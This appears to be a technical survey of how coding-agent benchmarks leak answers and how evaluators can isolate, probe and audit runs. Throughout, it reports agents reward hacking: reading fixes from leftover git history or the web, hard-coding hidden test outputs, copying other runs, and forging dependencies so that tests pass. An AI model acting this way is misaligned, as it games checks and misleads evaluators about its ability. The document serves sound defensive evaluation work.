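SWE-bench's containers leaked later commits in this way, and Dan and colleagues note that SWE-Bench Pro's did too. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how they encountered the SWE-Bench Pro leak at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. During training, their Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they found that the agent was searching the history for the relevant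 commit and reading the fix.

Adams and colleagues found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's containers, although SWE-PolyBench's published containers did not have it. SWE-bench Multilingual had removed the other branches but kept the tags, which are names that projects give to particular commits, often releases. A tag on a later release can leave the fix accessible.

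In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain estimates how often this happens. An auditing agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without seeing which had passed. It found that the model had searched the history for the fix in 9% of them and had found the fix on the web in 57%. The 9% figure might be higher in a closed-network run, because an agent that finds the fix on the web has no reason to search the history.

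When Cursor sealed the history and restricted the network, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Because Cursor made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of each drop came from sealing the history.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits, but Cursor had already downloaded its copies of the containers. Evaluators need to check the copies they run, even if the benchmark has published a correction.

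### Cleaning a repository

Cursor deletes the `.git` directory before the agent starts and creates a new repository with a single commit. The evaluation harness restores the original history for grading so that the tests run as usual. During the run, the agent has no history to search, so it also loses the older commits that developers legitimately use to find out when and why a line changed.

The company Superconductor keeps the older history in its own benchmark and removes the rest. Its cleanup has several steps:

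- keep the current branch and the commits that lead up to the starting point
- remove every remote and every other name that points to a commit
- delete git's temporary pointers
- expire the reflog, git's local record of where branches have pointed
- prune the commits and files that nothing refers to any longer

The later steps are necessary because deleting a branch removes only its name. The commits stay on disk until git prunes them, and git won't prune a commit that the reflog still lists.

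The single commit is safer for a closed-book test because the evaluator doesn't have to trust that every pointer is gone. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent works in a realistic project has a reason to use the longer procedure.

### Installed software and test files

The fix can also be in software installed alongside the project. In one SWE-bench Multilingual task that Jain describes, the agent had to repair a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for processing data. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy worked correctly because the container was built after the bug was fixed. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

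In a closed sandbox, that search would have failed, but an agent could still have run the newer program on test inputs and copied its behavior. An installed Python library is a bigger problem because it normally includes readable source code. A cache of downloaded packages can contain the same code even if nobody installed it. The evaluator should therefore search the whole container for other versions of the project under test, not just the project's own directory.

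Leftover test files give away less than the fix, but sometimes enough. One agent in Jain's study obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message directly into its code. During their repair of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues replaced 40 container images because of leaked test and fixture files or nonstandard instructions. (Fixtures are sample data that tests read.)

The engineers also found solutions in the task descriptions. One description included which block of code to change and around which function call. The corrected version specifies only how the program should behave when decryption fails. The engineers repaired 18 such tasks and discarded four. They rejected automated complaints about 45 tasks, 26 of which had been flagged for giving away the solution, so a person still needs to check a model's judgment that a description leaks the solution.

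Hidden tests are easiest to protect if they never enter the agent's container. Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark uses mathematical modeling contests, keep the scoring data in a separate container. The agent's container has the problem, its attachments and a list of the names and types of the values to report.

### Answers from other runs

An agent can also find answers that other agents have left behind. In the earlier version of DoGBench, 6% of runs copied from other agents' trajectories because the agents shared a host machine. Masking the projects' names did not stop agents from reading files stored on that machine.

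Liu and colleagues have found no confirmed case of copying since they moved to fresh containers. They check by comparing the agents' documentation with the published version and inspecting the trajectories for attempts to access that version.

Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generated the programs for *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* from scratch, so the tasks had no upstream fix. They ran six models in GitHub Copilot's command-line harness. After OpenAI disclosed an incident in which agents had communicated across environments, the researchers searched their own records for similar behavior.

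In 72 of about 43,000 trajectories (0.17%), the agent searched Copilot's session store, a database of earlier sessions. Other agents looked for solution files elsewhere on the machine. File permissions stopped them from reading those files, but all the agents shared a directory for temporary files, and some had left intermediate work there.

Balepur and colleagues checked in two ways whether this had affected their results. They first excluded every trajectory that could have had access to another run. This removed 11% of the total, mostly for harmless use of the temporary directory. They then reran a smaller set of tasks with four of the models. Each agent worked in a container that held only its own input files, under a separate user account without administrator rights, and with session search switched off. Both checks showed the same trends as the main results.

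This is good evidence that the study's conclusions hold, but it doesn't show that such leaks are harmless in general. The agents already solved nearly all of the original tasks, so copying could have added little to their scores. The same access could matter more on a benchmark that agents often fail.

Singh (2026) threw out a complete set of results in *DreamBench-SWE* because a leak was possible. The benchmark tests whether a coding agent makes good use of what it learned in earlier sessions. In a typical task, a reviewer asks for an exact marker in all future exports, and a later session tests whether the agent includes it. The marker is a random string that the later prompt omits, so the agent should get it only from memory.

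An audit of the first run found that agents could read files outside their task's directory. A second model, which processed the memories between sessions, could run from the benchmark's main directory. Both the agents and the second model could reach the hidden tests and reference solutions. Singh stopped using the results as evidence without needing proof that either had read those files.

It isn't clear whether the leak raised any scores. One memory method scored about 73% before the correction and 59% in an early table from the isolated setup, but the 59% comes from a single random seed. The full three-seed run that Singh reports for that version of the benchmark gave 73% again.

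In the new setup, each agent call runs in its own container with only the current task's files and a read-only copy of the harness's login files. If the container isn't available, the software records an isolation failure instead of running the agent without it. Singh claims isolation only for the file system, because the containers keep an ordinary network connection to reach the hosted model. Network access is less of a problem here than in a bug-repair benchmark, since a freshly generated random marker is unlikely to be on the web.

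A fresh container doesn't help if the harness loads saved files into it. Liu and Han therefore give Claude Code a new configuration directory for every attempt. The evaluator also has to destroy the old container, or at least keep its files away from later agents.

### What stops working offline

The agent must still be able to work in the cleaned sandbox, so its harness has to be installed before the network closes. Installation can be difficult even with the network open. Two of the three harnesses that Dan and colleagues compared, OpenCode and Pi, failed to install on some SWE-Bench Pro images. Some of the images lacked a recent version of a standard C++ library, and others relied on package sources for an operating system that was no longer supported. The researchers added the missing system packages and ran all three harnesses on the same corrected images.

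A harness can also start normally but lack one of its tools. Liu and Han measured the effect by running OpenCode offline with and without the search program it normally downloads. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenCode without the program scored 11 points (five tasks) lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 4 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the larger set of easier tasks, the difference was about 2 points, in opposite directions for the two Qwen models.

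These results don't show a consistent loss, probably in part because the agent can also search files from the command line. But 45 tasks are too few to detect a loss reliably. Installing the program is still the right choice, because otherwise a comparison between harnesses partly measures how well each works without a network.

Tools for running tests are probably more important. Singh's containers include git and Codex but neither Python nor pytest, a common Python testing program, so the agents can edit code but can't run the project's Python tests. In Dan and colleagues' harness comparison, an agent that ran tests after its last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, controlling for harness, programming language and run length. This is a correlation, and agents may test more when they are close to a solution, but it suggests that Singh's agents would score higher with a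 working test environment. As Singh points out, the limitation applies equally to all the memory systems, so it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison.

Some tasks can't be graded offline. Liu and Han dropped eight of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from the Python HTTP library requests, because the tests call a public web service and hang without it. An evaluator can keep such tasks by running a local copy of the service or by reopening the network for grading after the agent has stopped.

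Some datasets help evaluators find tasks whose bug reports link to pages that the agent can't open. The metadata in *SWE rebench*, a collection of coding tasks on Hugging Face, includes a check named `has_hyperlinks`, which seems to be one of the criteria for excluding tasks from a smaller "lite" selection.

Copying the linked material into the sandbox keeps the task usable. Wu and colleagues copy in the official attachments and 21 figures from the contest papers. In six of their 18 tasks, the figures show details that the text doesn't give, such as the shape of a curve, so an agent without them would be missing part of the problem.

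Linked discussions need more care because they often end with the solution. For some DoGBench tasks, Liu and colleagues write the description from linked issues and discussions. They explain why the documentation has to change but leave out how the maintainer changed it.

### Forged dependencies

An agent can still pass when a package is missing. The fake dependencies in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 runs passed the tests in the agents' own sandboxes, so closing the network can also make a score too high.

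The fakes worked because the original benchmark ran its tests in the sandbox the agent had just used. The grading program restored only the test files, so the agent's other changes remained. Dan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a scripted agent that received full marks by tampering with a program the tests depend on, without changing the project's code. In the real runs, agents altered the sandbox's store of downloaded packages or supplied a made-up version of the missing package. Neither change appears in the patch, which records only changes to the project.

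Grading the patch in a fresh container catches these fakes, because they stay behind in the old sandbox. When that grade differs from the one in the agent's own sandbox, Dan and colleagues grade the patch twice more in clean containers and take the majority of the three clean results. This keeps an unreliable test from deciding the outcome.

The agent may not have been trying to deceive anyone, since programmers often write a temporary stand-in for software they can't install. The patch should still count as a failure, because it wouldn't work for anyone who has the real package.

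Clean grading doesn't catch a fake that is part of the patch, such as an imitation library added to the project. Dan and colleagues separately search the patches for dependencies redirected to local files, checksums for packages the container never had, and large new directories that resemble outside software. Their comparison of three harnesses is less protected because they graded those runs only once, in the agents' own containers.

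The clean container must also include everything an honest solution needs. Dan and colleagues discarded a task in which one test needed a program that the container lacked. The test was skipped, and the grader counted the skip as a failure whatever the agent had written. In another task, the container's offline cache lacked a package, which the grader now downloads.

### How missing materials bias the score

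When something necessary is missing, an agent can fail a task that its model knows how to solve. The size of the error depends on how many tasks are affected and how often the agent would otherwise have passed them:

loss = share of tasks affected × pass rate on those tasks with the materials present

If Liu and Han had kept the eight tasks that hang offline and counted them as failures, a model that could solve all eight would have lost 8/500, or 1.6 points. That loss would have inflated the retrieval effect. Dropping the tasks avoids this, but it leaves 492 tasks, none from the requests library, so the score isn't quite comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

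Evaluators can find many missing materials before they test any model. Dan and colleagues checked that the reference solution passes every task and that an empty patch fails every task. If the reference solution fails in a closed grading container, the container is probably missing something. This check doesn't show whether an agent has what it needs to find the solution. SWE-Bench Pro V2 provides better evidence of that, because at least one leading model solved each of the 642 tasks with the network closed, so nothing indispensable can have been missing. Weaker models may still have needed documentation that stronger ones didn't.

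If an evaluator can't predict which packages agents will need, a package mirror can supply them. In Liu and Han's runs, the agent could reach the model endpoint and the host machine, which served such a mirror. Cursor's proxy instead allows connections to public package registries on a list, an approach Jain calls a best-effort control.

Either arrangement makes honest failures less likely but gives the agent another way to get the answer. Adams and colleagues saw an agent try to download a release of astropy, the astronomy library it was repairing, to read the source code. The command failed, but a working mirror with that release would have supplied the code.

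The evaluator can narrow this route by removing the project under test and every package released after the bug report from the mirror. The date limit matters because some packages contain copies of others. For example, pip, Python's standard package installer, includes a copy of requests, so a recent version of pip could give an agent the repaired code even if requests has been removed from the mirror.

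## Checking that the isolation holds

Isolation can fail without any visible sign. If a firewall rule doesn't load or a search tool stays on, the agent still works normally and its score looks plausible. The evaluator therefore has to test the isolation before the agent starts, log the traffic during the run and audit the trajectory afterwards.

### Reading the final rules

The quickest check is to read the network rules that will apply to the run. They may differ from what the evaluator intended, because the software often builds them from several files. Hawk, for example, combines the task's own files with the evaluator's settings. METR recommends generating the final rules before a sensitive run and confirming that they permit only the intended destinations.

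When Hawk's egress proxy serves a sandbox, the sandbox's list of permitted domains is empty, and the proxy's policy lists the permitted hosts instead. An evaluator who checked only the sandbox's list could mistake a sandbox with access to several websites for a closed one.

Software can catch some errors. Harbor, for instance, rejects a policy that the chosen service can't enforce, but it would accept a host added to the allowlist by mistake. METR acknowledges that Hawk doesn't yet test the isolation before a run. The rules specify only what the network should block, so the evaluator also needs isolation probes to find out what it actually blocks.

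### Probing from inside the sandbox

*Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in locked-down environments, describes a set of probes that run once in each sandbox before the agent starts. Direct probes try each forbidden operation and should fail. Adversarial probes try to get around the restrictions, for example from a child process or by numerical address. Enablement probes try permitted operations and should succeed.

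For a closed-network run with a relay, the probes could look like this:

| Probe | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Download a page from a public site by name | Fails |
| Connect to a public site by numerical address, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Fails |
| Look up the address of a public site | Returns no real address |
| Connect to another run's container | Fails |
| Send a model request that declares web search | No search takes place, and the relay logs the removal or refusal |
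| Send an ordinary model request | Returns a reply |
| Save a file in the agent's working directory | Succeeds |

The evaluator needs to confirm both that forbidden routes fail and that an ordinary model request succeeds. A sandbox with no working network would pass every test of a forbidden route, but the agent would then fail its tasks because the harness couldn't reach the model. An ordinary model request would succeed even if the sandbox had open internet access. The search probe should ask about something recent, because a model that can answer from memory may not search even if the tool is available.

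A single failed download is weak evidence of isolation. The site may be down, the container may lack the download program, or the name lookup may fail even though a connection by IP address would work. The evaluator can rule out most of these explanations by running the same probe from a machine with internet access. If the probe succeeds there and fails in the sandbox, the block is the likely cause. On Windows, *RECREATIONWORLD* similarly tests the block against a destination that is otherwise reachable, when it has one.

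A probe can also seem to succeed when nothing has left the sandbox. On some of Hawk's restricted networks, name lookups return placeholder addresses. In another Hawk configuration, the proxy accepts each connection before contacting the destination, so every port looks open. The proxy in *Permission Denied* answers requests for blocked sites with an error code, which a poorly written probe could count as a reply from the site. A reliable probe checks for content that only the real site could return.

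The probes have to run under the agent's user account. *RECREATIONWORLD*'s firewall rules on Ubuntu apply only to that account, so an administrator's probe would reach the internet and raise a false alarm. It would be more serious if a rule covered the wrong account and the probe ran under that account too, because the probe would be blocked as expected while the agent could still reach the internet.

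Some probes test for ways to bypass the network rules. Before the model starts work on SWE-bench Verified, the software in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) checks that the container has no name lookup, no direct connection out and no Docker socket. A Docker socket connects to the program that manages the host's containers, so an agent with access to it could take control of the host, and closing the container's network would then offer little protection.

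Network probes can't detect answers that are already in the sandbox. *Same Model, Different Harness* also turned the network off for SWE-Bench Pro, but left the original git metadata in those containers. *RECREATIONWORLD* checks files as well, by confirming that the agent's account can't read the protected folders. One agent that couldn't open the original application's files still learned from the list of running processes which framework the application used, though its program still passed only 3.6% of the programmatic tests.

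The probes have to run after the last change to the network rules, since a benchmark may leave the network open during setup. They also shouldn't leave anything for the agent to find, so the software in *Permission Denied* deletes the probes' working files and verifies the deletion before the agent starts.

### When a probe fails

*RECREATIONWORLD* treats a failed probe as an infrastructure failure and aborts the run without scoring the model. *Permission Denied* also never counts a failed probe against the agent. Recording a zero would penalize the model for a broken firewall, and letting the run continue could give it credit for an answer it looked up.

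Restarting a run after a failed probe doesn't bias the score, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. But if a task's container fails the probe every time, dropping the task can bias the score by changing the mix of tasks, so the evaluator should repair the container instead.

### Logs outside the agent's reach

Probes test the isolation only at the moment they run, and only on the routes the evaluator thought of. A traffic log covers the whole run. It should come from the relay, the egress proxy or the host's firewall, where the agent's commands can't alter it. It should also include the relay's record of each model request, because a connection log won't show searches that the provider runs.

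Hawk's egress proxy logs requests with their method, host, path and status code, along with the rule that permitted or refused each one. METR describes this log as best effort, because it can lose records and includes refused requests only up to a limit. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that the agent made no request. The blocking doesn't depend on the log, so a lost record doesn't let a request through.

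In a sandbox with no route out, an attempted connection fails without reaching a proxy that could record it, so the only evidence of the attempt may be in the trajectory. An evaluator who wants to count attempts therefore can't rely on the proxy's log alone.

The probes can also test the logging. If a probe sends a forbidden request to the proxy and the log has no entry for it, the log may also be missing some of the agent's requests. The evaluator could repeat the probes after the agent stops, before changing any network rules, to check that blocking and logging still work.

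The agent shouldn't be able to read the evaluator's logs either. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026), agents build AI systems for a simulated business customer. The agent's container can access only its own log files, because even the name of the customer's log would reveal that the customer is a simulation.

### Attempts, successful fetches and use

Logs show which connections took place, but usually not whether they affected the answer. To find out, the evaluator has to examine what each connection returned and what the agent did with it. A web search that returns nothing useful is only an attempt, while downloading a solution is a successful fetch even if the agent ignores it. A distinctive piece of the downloaded code in the agent's patch is evidence that the agent used it.

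Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, built these distinctions into an audit. They gave agents millions of short texts to process, for example by deciding whether a person or an AI wrote each one. The budget was too small to send every text to a language model, so the agents had to build a cheaper method. The agents had internet access through a proxy that blocked known sources of the correct answers and models trained on them.

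After each run, a separate judge agent examined the trajectory, the files and the proxy's log, and gave one of three verdicts. The last column of the table adds what each verdict would mean in a closed-network run.

| Finding | Verdict | Isolation in a closed-network run |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the answers or a model trained on them | Clean | No sign of failure |
| Unsuccessful attempt | Clean | Held against this attempt |
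| Successful fetch, certainly not used | Clean | Failed |
| Successful fetch, use uncertain | Needs review | Failed |
| Successful fetch, certainly used | Contaminated | Failed |

The verdicts are about whether a score is usable. An evaluator who claims that the network was closed should separately record whether anything got in, because even a harmless fetch in one run shows that a route is open for the other runs.

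The judge found one of the 60 main runs contaminated. In that run, GLM 5.3 Flash had downloaded from a site missing from the blocklist a detector of AI-written text that was trained partly on the test data. The run scored 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The final results use a clean rerun instead, and in them the model averaged 0.742 over two runs. The download may account for the difference, but two runs are too few to be sure.

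This audit was useful, but it isn't strong evidence that the judge would catch every leak. This one was easy to find because the agent had described the download in its final summary. The judge and the agent were also the same model, GLM 5.3 Flash, so they might share blind spots.

### Searching for leaked material

Srivastava and colleagues use a simpler scan, followed by human review. Before any scored run of a task, they do a trial run, and software searches its files, model calls and event log for phrases that could indicate a leak. They deliberately made the scan oversensitive. Across seven tasks it produced 348 hits, and reviewers found no real leaks among them. Some false alarms came from the phrase "ground truth," which agents used for test cases they had made up.

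The scan looks for leaked task files and context rather than network traffic, so it would complement a connection log. Because it happens before the scored runs, it can't detect a leak that first appears in one of them. An evaluator can't work out from the 348 false alarms how many real leaks the scan would miss, but can measure this by planting leaks in some test trajectories and counting how many the scan finds.

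In the web tasks of *RECREATIONWORLD*, the agent's browser necessarily receives the code of the site that the agent has to recreate, so the evaluators scan each submission for copied code. The scan caught a Gemini 3.7 Flash run that had reused the original page in bulk, but missed another run by the same model that had transformed the copied material.

### The ARC-AGI-3 audit

An audit can also uncover routes that the evaluator hadn't considered. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an audit that predates the study that uncovered the Codex Apps search tool. A Codex agent played ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, and the prompt withheld each game's real name to keep the agent from using it to find scorecards and solutions online.

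The audit found that the agent could still learn the name from several places, including the game server's interface and the list of running processes. The container had internet access, and Codex's web search was on. The agent could also start a second copy of a game and try moves that didn't count towards its score.

Rodionov then checked earlier runs for signs that agents had exploited these weaknesses. One agent appeared to have downloaded a scorecard or related material, and another appeared to have started a second copy of its game. Several others had tried to search the web but did not seem to have found anything useful. Simpler versions of the agent, with fewer constraints on their behavior, were more likely to use such routes, so auditing only the main version could have missed them.

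Rodionov closed the routes found in the audit. The new setup removes the game's name and all references to ARC from the agent's environment, lets the agent connect only to OpenAI's services, disables web search and rejects a second copy of the game. Removing the name gives some protection even if another control fails, because an agent that regained web search wouldn't know what to look up.

Rodionov doesn't claim that these measures stop every possible agent. Codex Apps later provided a way around similar controls, so the evaluator has to repeat the audit whenever the harness changes.

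### Deciding which runs to exclude

Sonthalia and colleagues replaced only the contaminated run and kept the other 59, although those had used the same incomplete blocklist. Rodionov discarded every result from the vulnerable setup, including runs with no sign of a leak. Replacing one run takes much less work, but it relies on the audit having found every contaminated run. Discarding everything is safer when all the runs could have leaked by the same route and the audit might have missed some leaks.

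Repeating individual runs can also bias the score. Suppose an agent solves a hard task unaided in 30% of runs and gets stuck in the other 70%. In half of the stuck runs it searches the web, and in the other half it gives up. If the evaluator repeats each run that includes a search until the agent finishes without one, the final set has 30 successes for every 35 failures, and the score is 46% instead of 30%.

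The solution is to close the route before repeating the run. The agent may still get stuck and try to search, but the search will fail, so the run counts like any other. Sonthalia and colleagues added the missing site to their blocklist before the rerun.

Technical failures can cause a similar bias. In a follow-up on ARC-AGI-3, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov points out that an agent that struggles usually takes longer, so a crash or usage limit is more likely to interrupt it. Repeating only the interrupted games would therefore tend to replace low scores. If any of the 25 games in a block failed beyond recovery, Rodionov excluded the whole block and reran it. This happened once, after the host machine restarted.

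Restarting everything may be impractical for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. The evaluator should write down the rule for which runs count before seeing the scores, so that the scores can't influence it.

### Asking for a fact the model can't know

The test for undeclared search, which asks the model about something newer than its release, could be extended to a whole closed-network run. The evaluator would generate a random string, put it on a new public page and ask the agent for it. A string of 16 random hexadecimal digits has about 18 quintillion possible values, so a correct answer would almost certainly mean the string had reached the agent from outside its weights. The studies above did not use this control.

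The string must not appear in the prompt, the sandbox or any earlier conversation that the agent can read, or a correct answer could come from the evaluator's own files. The evaluator should also ask for the string in a separate run from the scored tasks, since an odd request to find a web page could change how the agent approaches them.

As in the simpler test, a wrong answer doesn't prove isolation, because the model may not have tried to search or the search engine may not have indexed the page yet. A wrong answer is more informative if the evaluator first confirms that the same agent finds the string with search turned on. This check is especially important for a search tool that uses a stored index, because a page published that morning probably isn't in it.

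Even then, the test covers only routes that lead to that page. A sandbox might block the page's host but allow access to a package server that has the upstream fix. If a package server is on the allowlist, the evaluator can test it separately by requesting the contents of a package that the agent shouldn't be able to obtain.

If the evaluator uses a different page for each test run, an unexpected visit in the page's access log could also reveal a fetch, even if the agent never mentions the string. Search engines visit new pages too, so a visit alone doesn't prove a leak. The evaluator needs a new string for each new model because the old page may be in later models' training data.

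### What zero leaks can show

Suppose an evaluator audits 642 closed-network runs, one for each task in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and finds no leaks. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If each run leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

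The bound for n runs is 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3. For 642 runs, it is about 0.47%. Dan and colleagues found that 3.9% of Claude Opus 5 runs downloaded the task's repository when the network was open, about eight times that bound.

A leak can turn at most one failure into a pass, so a leak rate of at most 0.47% could raise the expected score by at most 0.47 percentage points. That is small enough to ignore in most comparisons, but not when two models are half a point apart.

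The shortcut works only when there are no leaks and *n* is fairly large. No leaks in 60 runs would give a bound of about 5%. One leak in 60, as in Sonthalia and colleagues' audit, gives about 7.7%.

The calculation also assumes that the audit catches every leak. If the audit detects only a share *s* of leaks, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*n* × *s*). Wang and colleagues' detector found 83% of leaked answers on one benchmark. At that rate, the bound for 642 runs would rise from 0.47% to 0.56%. At a detection rate of 50%, it would rise to 0.93%.

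The assumption that runs are independent is more doubtful, because a configuration error can affect many runs at once. In the extreme case, every run in a batch is exposed or none is. If the 642 runs came from ten such batches, the evaluator would have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of faulty batches would be about 26%. This is a good reason to run the probes before every run instead of once per benchmark.

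The bound also applies only to the model and tasks in the audit, because a model that tries to reach the internet more often could leak more often through the same gap. If the agent never tries, the evaluator will find no leaks even if the network is open. Counting blocked attempts gives a more direct measure of the barrier. If agents tried once to reach a code host in each of 32 runs and every attempt failed, the upper bound on an attempt's chance of success would be about 9%, much weaker than the 0.47% bound for all runs.

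### What to publish with the score

To let others judge the isolation, an evaluator should state:

- where the harness ran, and which destinations the sandbox could reach during setup, work and grading
- the exact model, API function, harness version and tool settings, including provider-hosted search
- which probes ran, under which account and how often, and what happened when one failed
- what the logs covered, where the evaluator kept them and what they could have missed
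- how many runs contained an attempt, a successful fetch or evidence of use, and how the evaluator defined each
- who or what audited the trajectories, how many they checked and how many planted leaks they found
- the rule for excluding or repeating runs, how many it affected and the score with and without them
- the upper bound on the leak rate, with its assumptions
- any part of the setup that was not isolated, as Singh does by declining to claim network isolation for DreamBench-SWE

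## What a closed-network score says about knowledge

Closing the network rules out retrieval, but a correct answer can still come from memory, reasoning, experiment or the supplied files. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 when it could reach only the model endpoint, but Dan and colleagues point out that the fixes were public before the models they tested came out. Their protocol prevents retrieval during the test but not memorization during training, so a model could get that score through very good reasoning or by remembering a great deal.

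To separate recall from other contributors to the score, evaluators can withhold the task materials, screen tasks for signs of memorization, or use tasks the model can't have seen.

### Asking for the answer without the materials

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and the name of each project, but none of its code, and asked them to name the file that needed changing. OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time. On bug reports from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, the best models scored about 55%. Some reports mention the file. On those that don't, o3 scored 70% for SWE-bench Verified and 47% for the outside projects.

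Naming the file is weak evidence that a model remembers the fix. One of the reports concerns `RidgeClassifierCV`, part of the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A model that knows how the library is organized could guess where to look, which would still be parametric knowledge, but of the project rather than the fix.

A second test examined the fix more directly. The researchers deleted the functions that the fix had changed and had eight models rewrite them from the bug report, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in each model's version also appeared in the maintainers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer bugs from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects. Most of the drop occurred among tasks from the same projects, so general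 familiarity with those projects can't fully explain it.

Even this overlap may not come from the fix, because a fix often changes only a few lines of a function and the buggy version was also public. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' functions were closer to the fixed version than to the buggy one by only a few percentage points, a gap that reasoning from the bug report could produce.

Stronger evidence came in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, and let it try for 15 turns to get the details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One judge model rated the responses, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer. All three models reproduced the fix or exact wording from the problem description for some tasks.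 Gemini produced the fix for a bug in the web framework Django from the task's identifier alone.

OpenAI published examples but no count, so it isn't clear how much memorization raised the scores. GPT-5.2 did solve 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't explicitly specified in the task description. The model's reasoning included the statement that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A pass that depends on an unguessable detail is much better evidence of recall than an ordinary pass.

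OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no complete fix reproduced word for word. OpenAI later reported that scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models, leaked fixes and memory could all have contributed to that rise.

Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions for 27 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, including 18 that no agent setup they tried had solved beforehand. In one of the repaired tasks, the tests expected the program to drop the ending `.app` from a name, but the original instructions didn't say so. An agent that reproduced the upstream fix from memory would normally have passed, because the fix satisfies its own tests. So the models probably weren't reproducing the upstream fixes on those 18 tasks. These tasks are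 not a representative sample, however, since agents had failed all of them.

### MirrorCode's memorization screen

A memorization screen checks each task for signs that models have memorized the answer. The evaluator can then compare results on tasks that pass the screen with results on those that don't.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organizations Epoch AI and METR, has agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, as ProgramBench does. The agents can run the original program and read its documentation, but they have no internet access. A solution counts only if its output matches the original's on every test, and Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from the agents. These restrictions keep the source code out of the run, but the 25 programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the code in training.

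According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen for memorization and failed to rebuild others that showed evidence of it. Epoch AI concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results, but can't rule out that it contributed to them.

That caution is justified. The successes suggest that a model can rebuild a program without having memorized it, provided the screen would have caught the memorization, and the failures show that some memorization isn't enough to rebuild a program. To measure how much memorization contributes to success, an evaluator would need success rates for programs that passed the screen and for comparable programs that didn't, along with an estimate of how many memorized programs the screen misses.

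The choice of programming language provides a further check on whether an agent is recalling the original code. On the leaderboard, agents generally write each program once in Go and once in Ada, a much rarer language. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in several languages. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Gotree was originally written in Go, so an agent writing in another language couldn't copy remembered lines directly, although it could reuse a remembered design.

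A model that has seen a large program in training can't necessarily rebuild it. In ProgramBench's results from May 2026, none of the nine models Yang and colleagues tested fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. These included SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, whose source code has been public for more than two decades. But a model needs to remember far less to reproduce a bug fix of a few lines, so memory could matter a great deal in SWE-bench even if it matters little in ProgramBench or MirrorCode.

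### Looking for remembered code in the result

Evaluators can also look for remembered code in what the agent submits. *RECREATIONWORLD*, the benchmark in which agents recreate applications, includes this check for four models on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows and Android. The evaluators removed comments, standard framework code and common syntax from both the original and the recreation. They then matched identical lines one to one and divided the number of matches by the length of the original.

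The median overlap ranged from 0.014% on Ubuntu to 0.088% on Windows. The highest overlap for any submission was 3.2%, on macOS. When the evaluators inspected the submissions with the most overlap, they found short fragments and no wholesale copying. They left out the web tasks, where the agent can see the page's code anyway.

These percentages make the overlap look much smaller than it was. The typical recreation was only about 17% as long as the original, so even if all of it had been copied, it could have matched only about 17% of the original's lines. Relative to the length of a typical recreation, the median overlap on Windows is still only about 0.5%, so large-scale copying from memory is unlikely to explain the scores.

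However, a model can remember how a program works and write it differently. Many agents also switched to another framework, including in 75% of the cases on Ubuntu and macOS where the original was built with web technology. After such a switch, the new code would have few lines identical to the original's, even if the model remembered the algorithm.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how much a text comparison can miss. They used pairs of models in which the second was the first after further training on a known collection of code. Both models completed functions from that collection, and a coding agent then ran the original function and the two completions on about ten sets of inputs. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorized if the second model's completion behaved like the original on at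 least 80% of the inputs but its text was clearly different, and the first model's completion didn't behave like the original.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met this definition, depending on the model and programming language. For another 0.3–1.0%, the second model reproduced the function nearly word for word and the first did not. A text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that the behavior test flagged.

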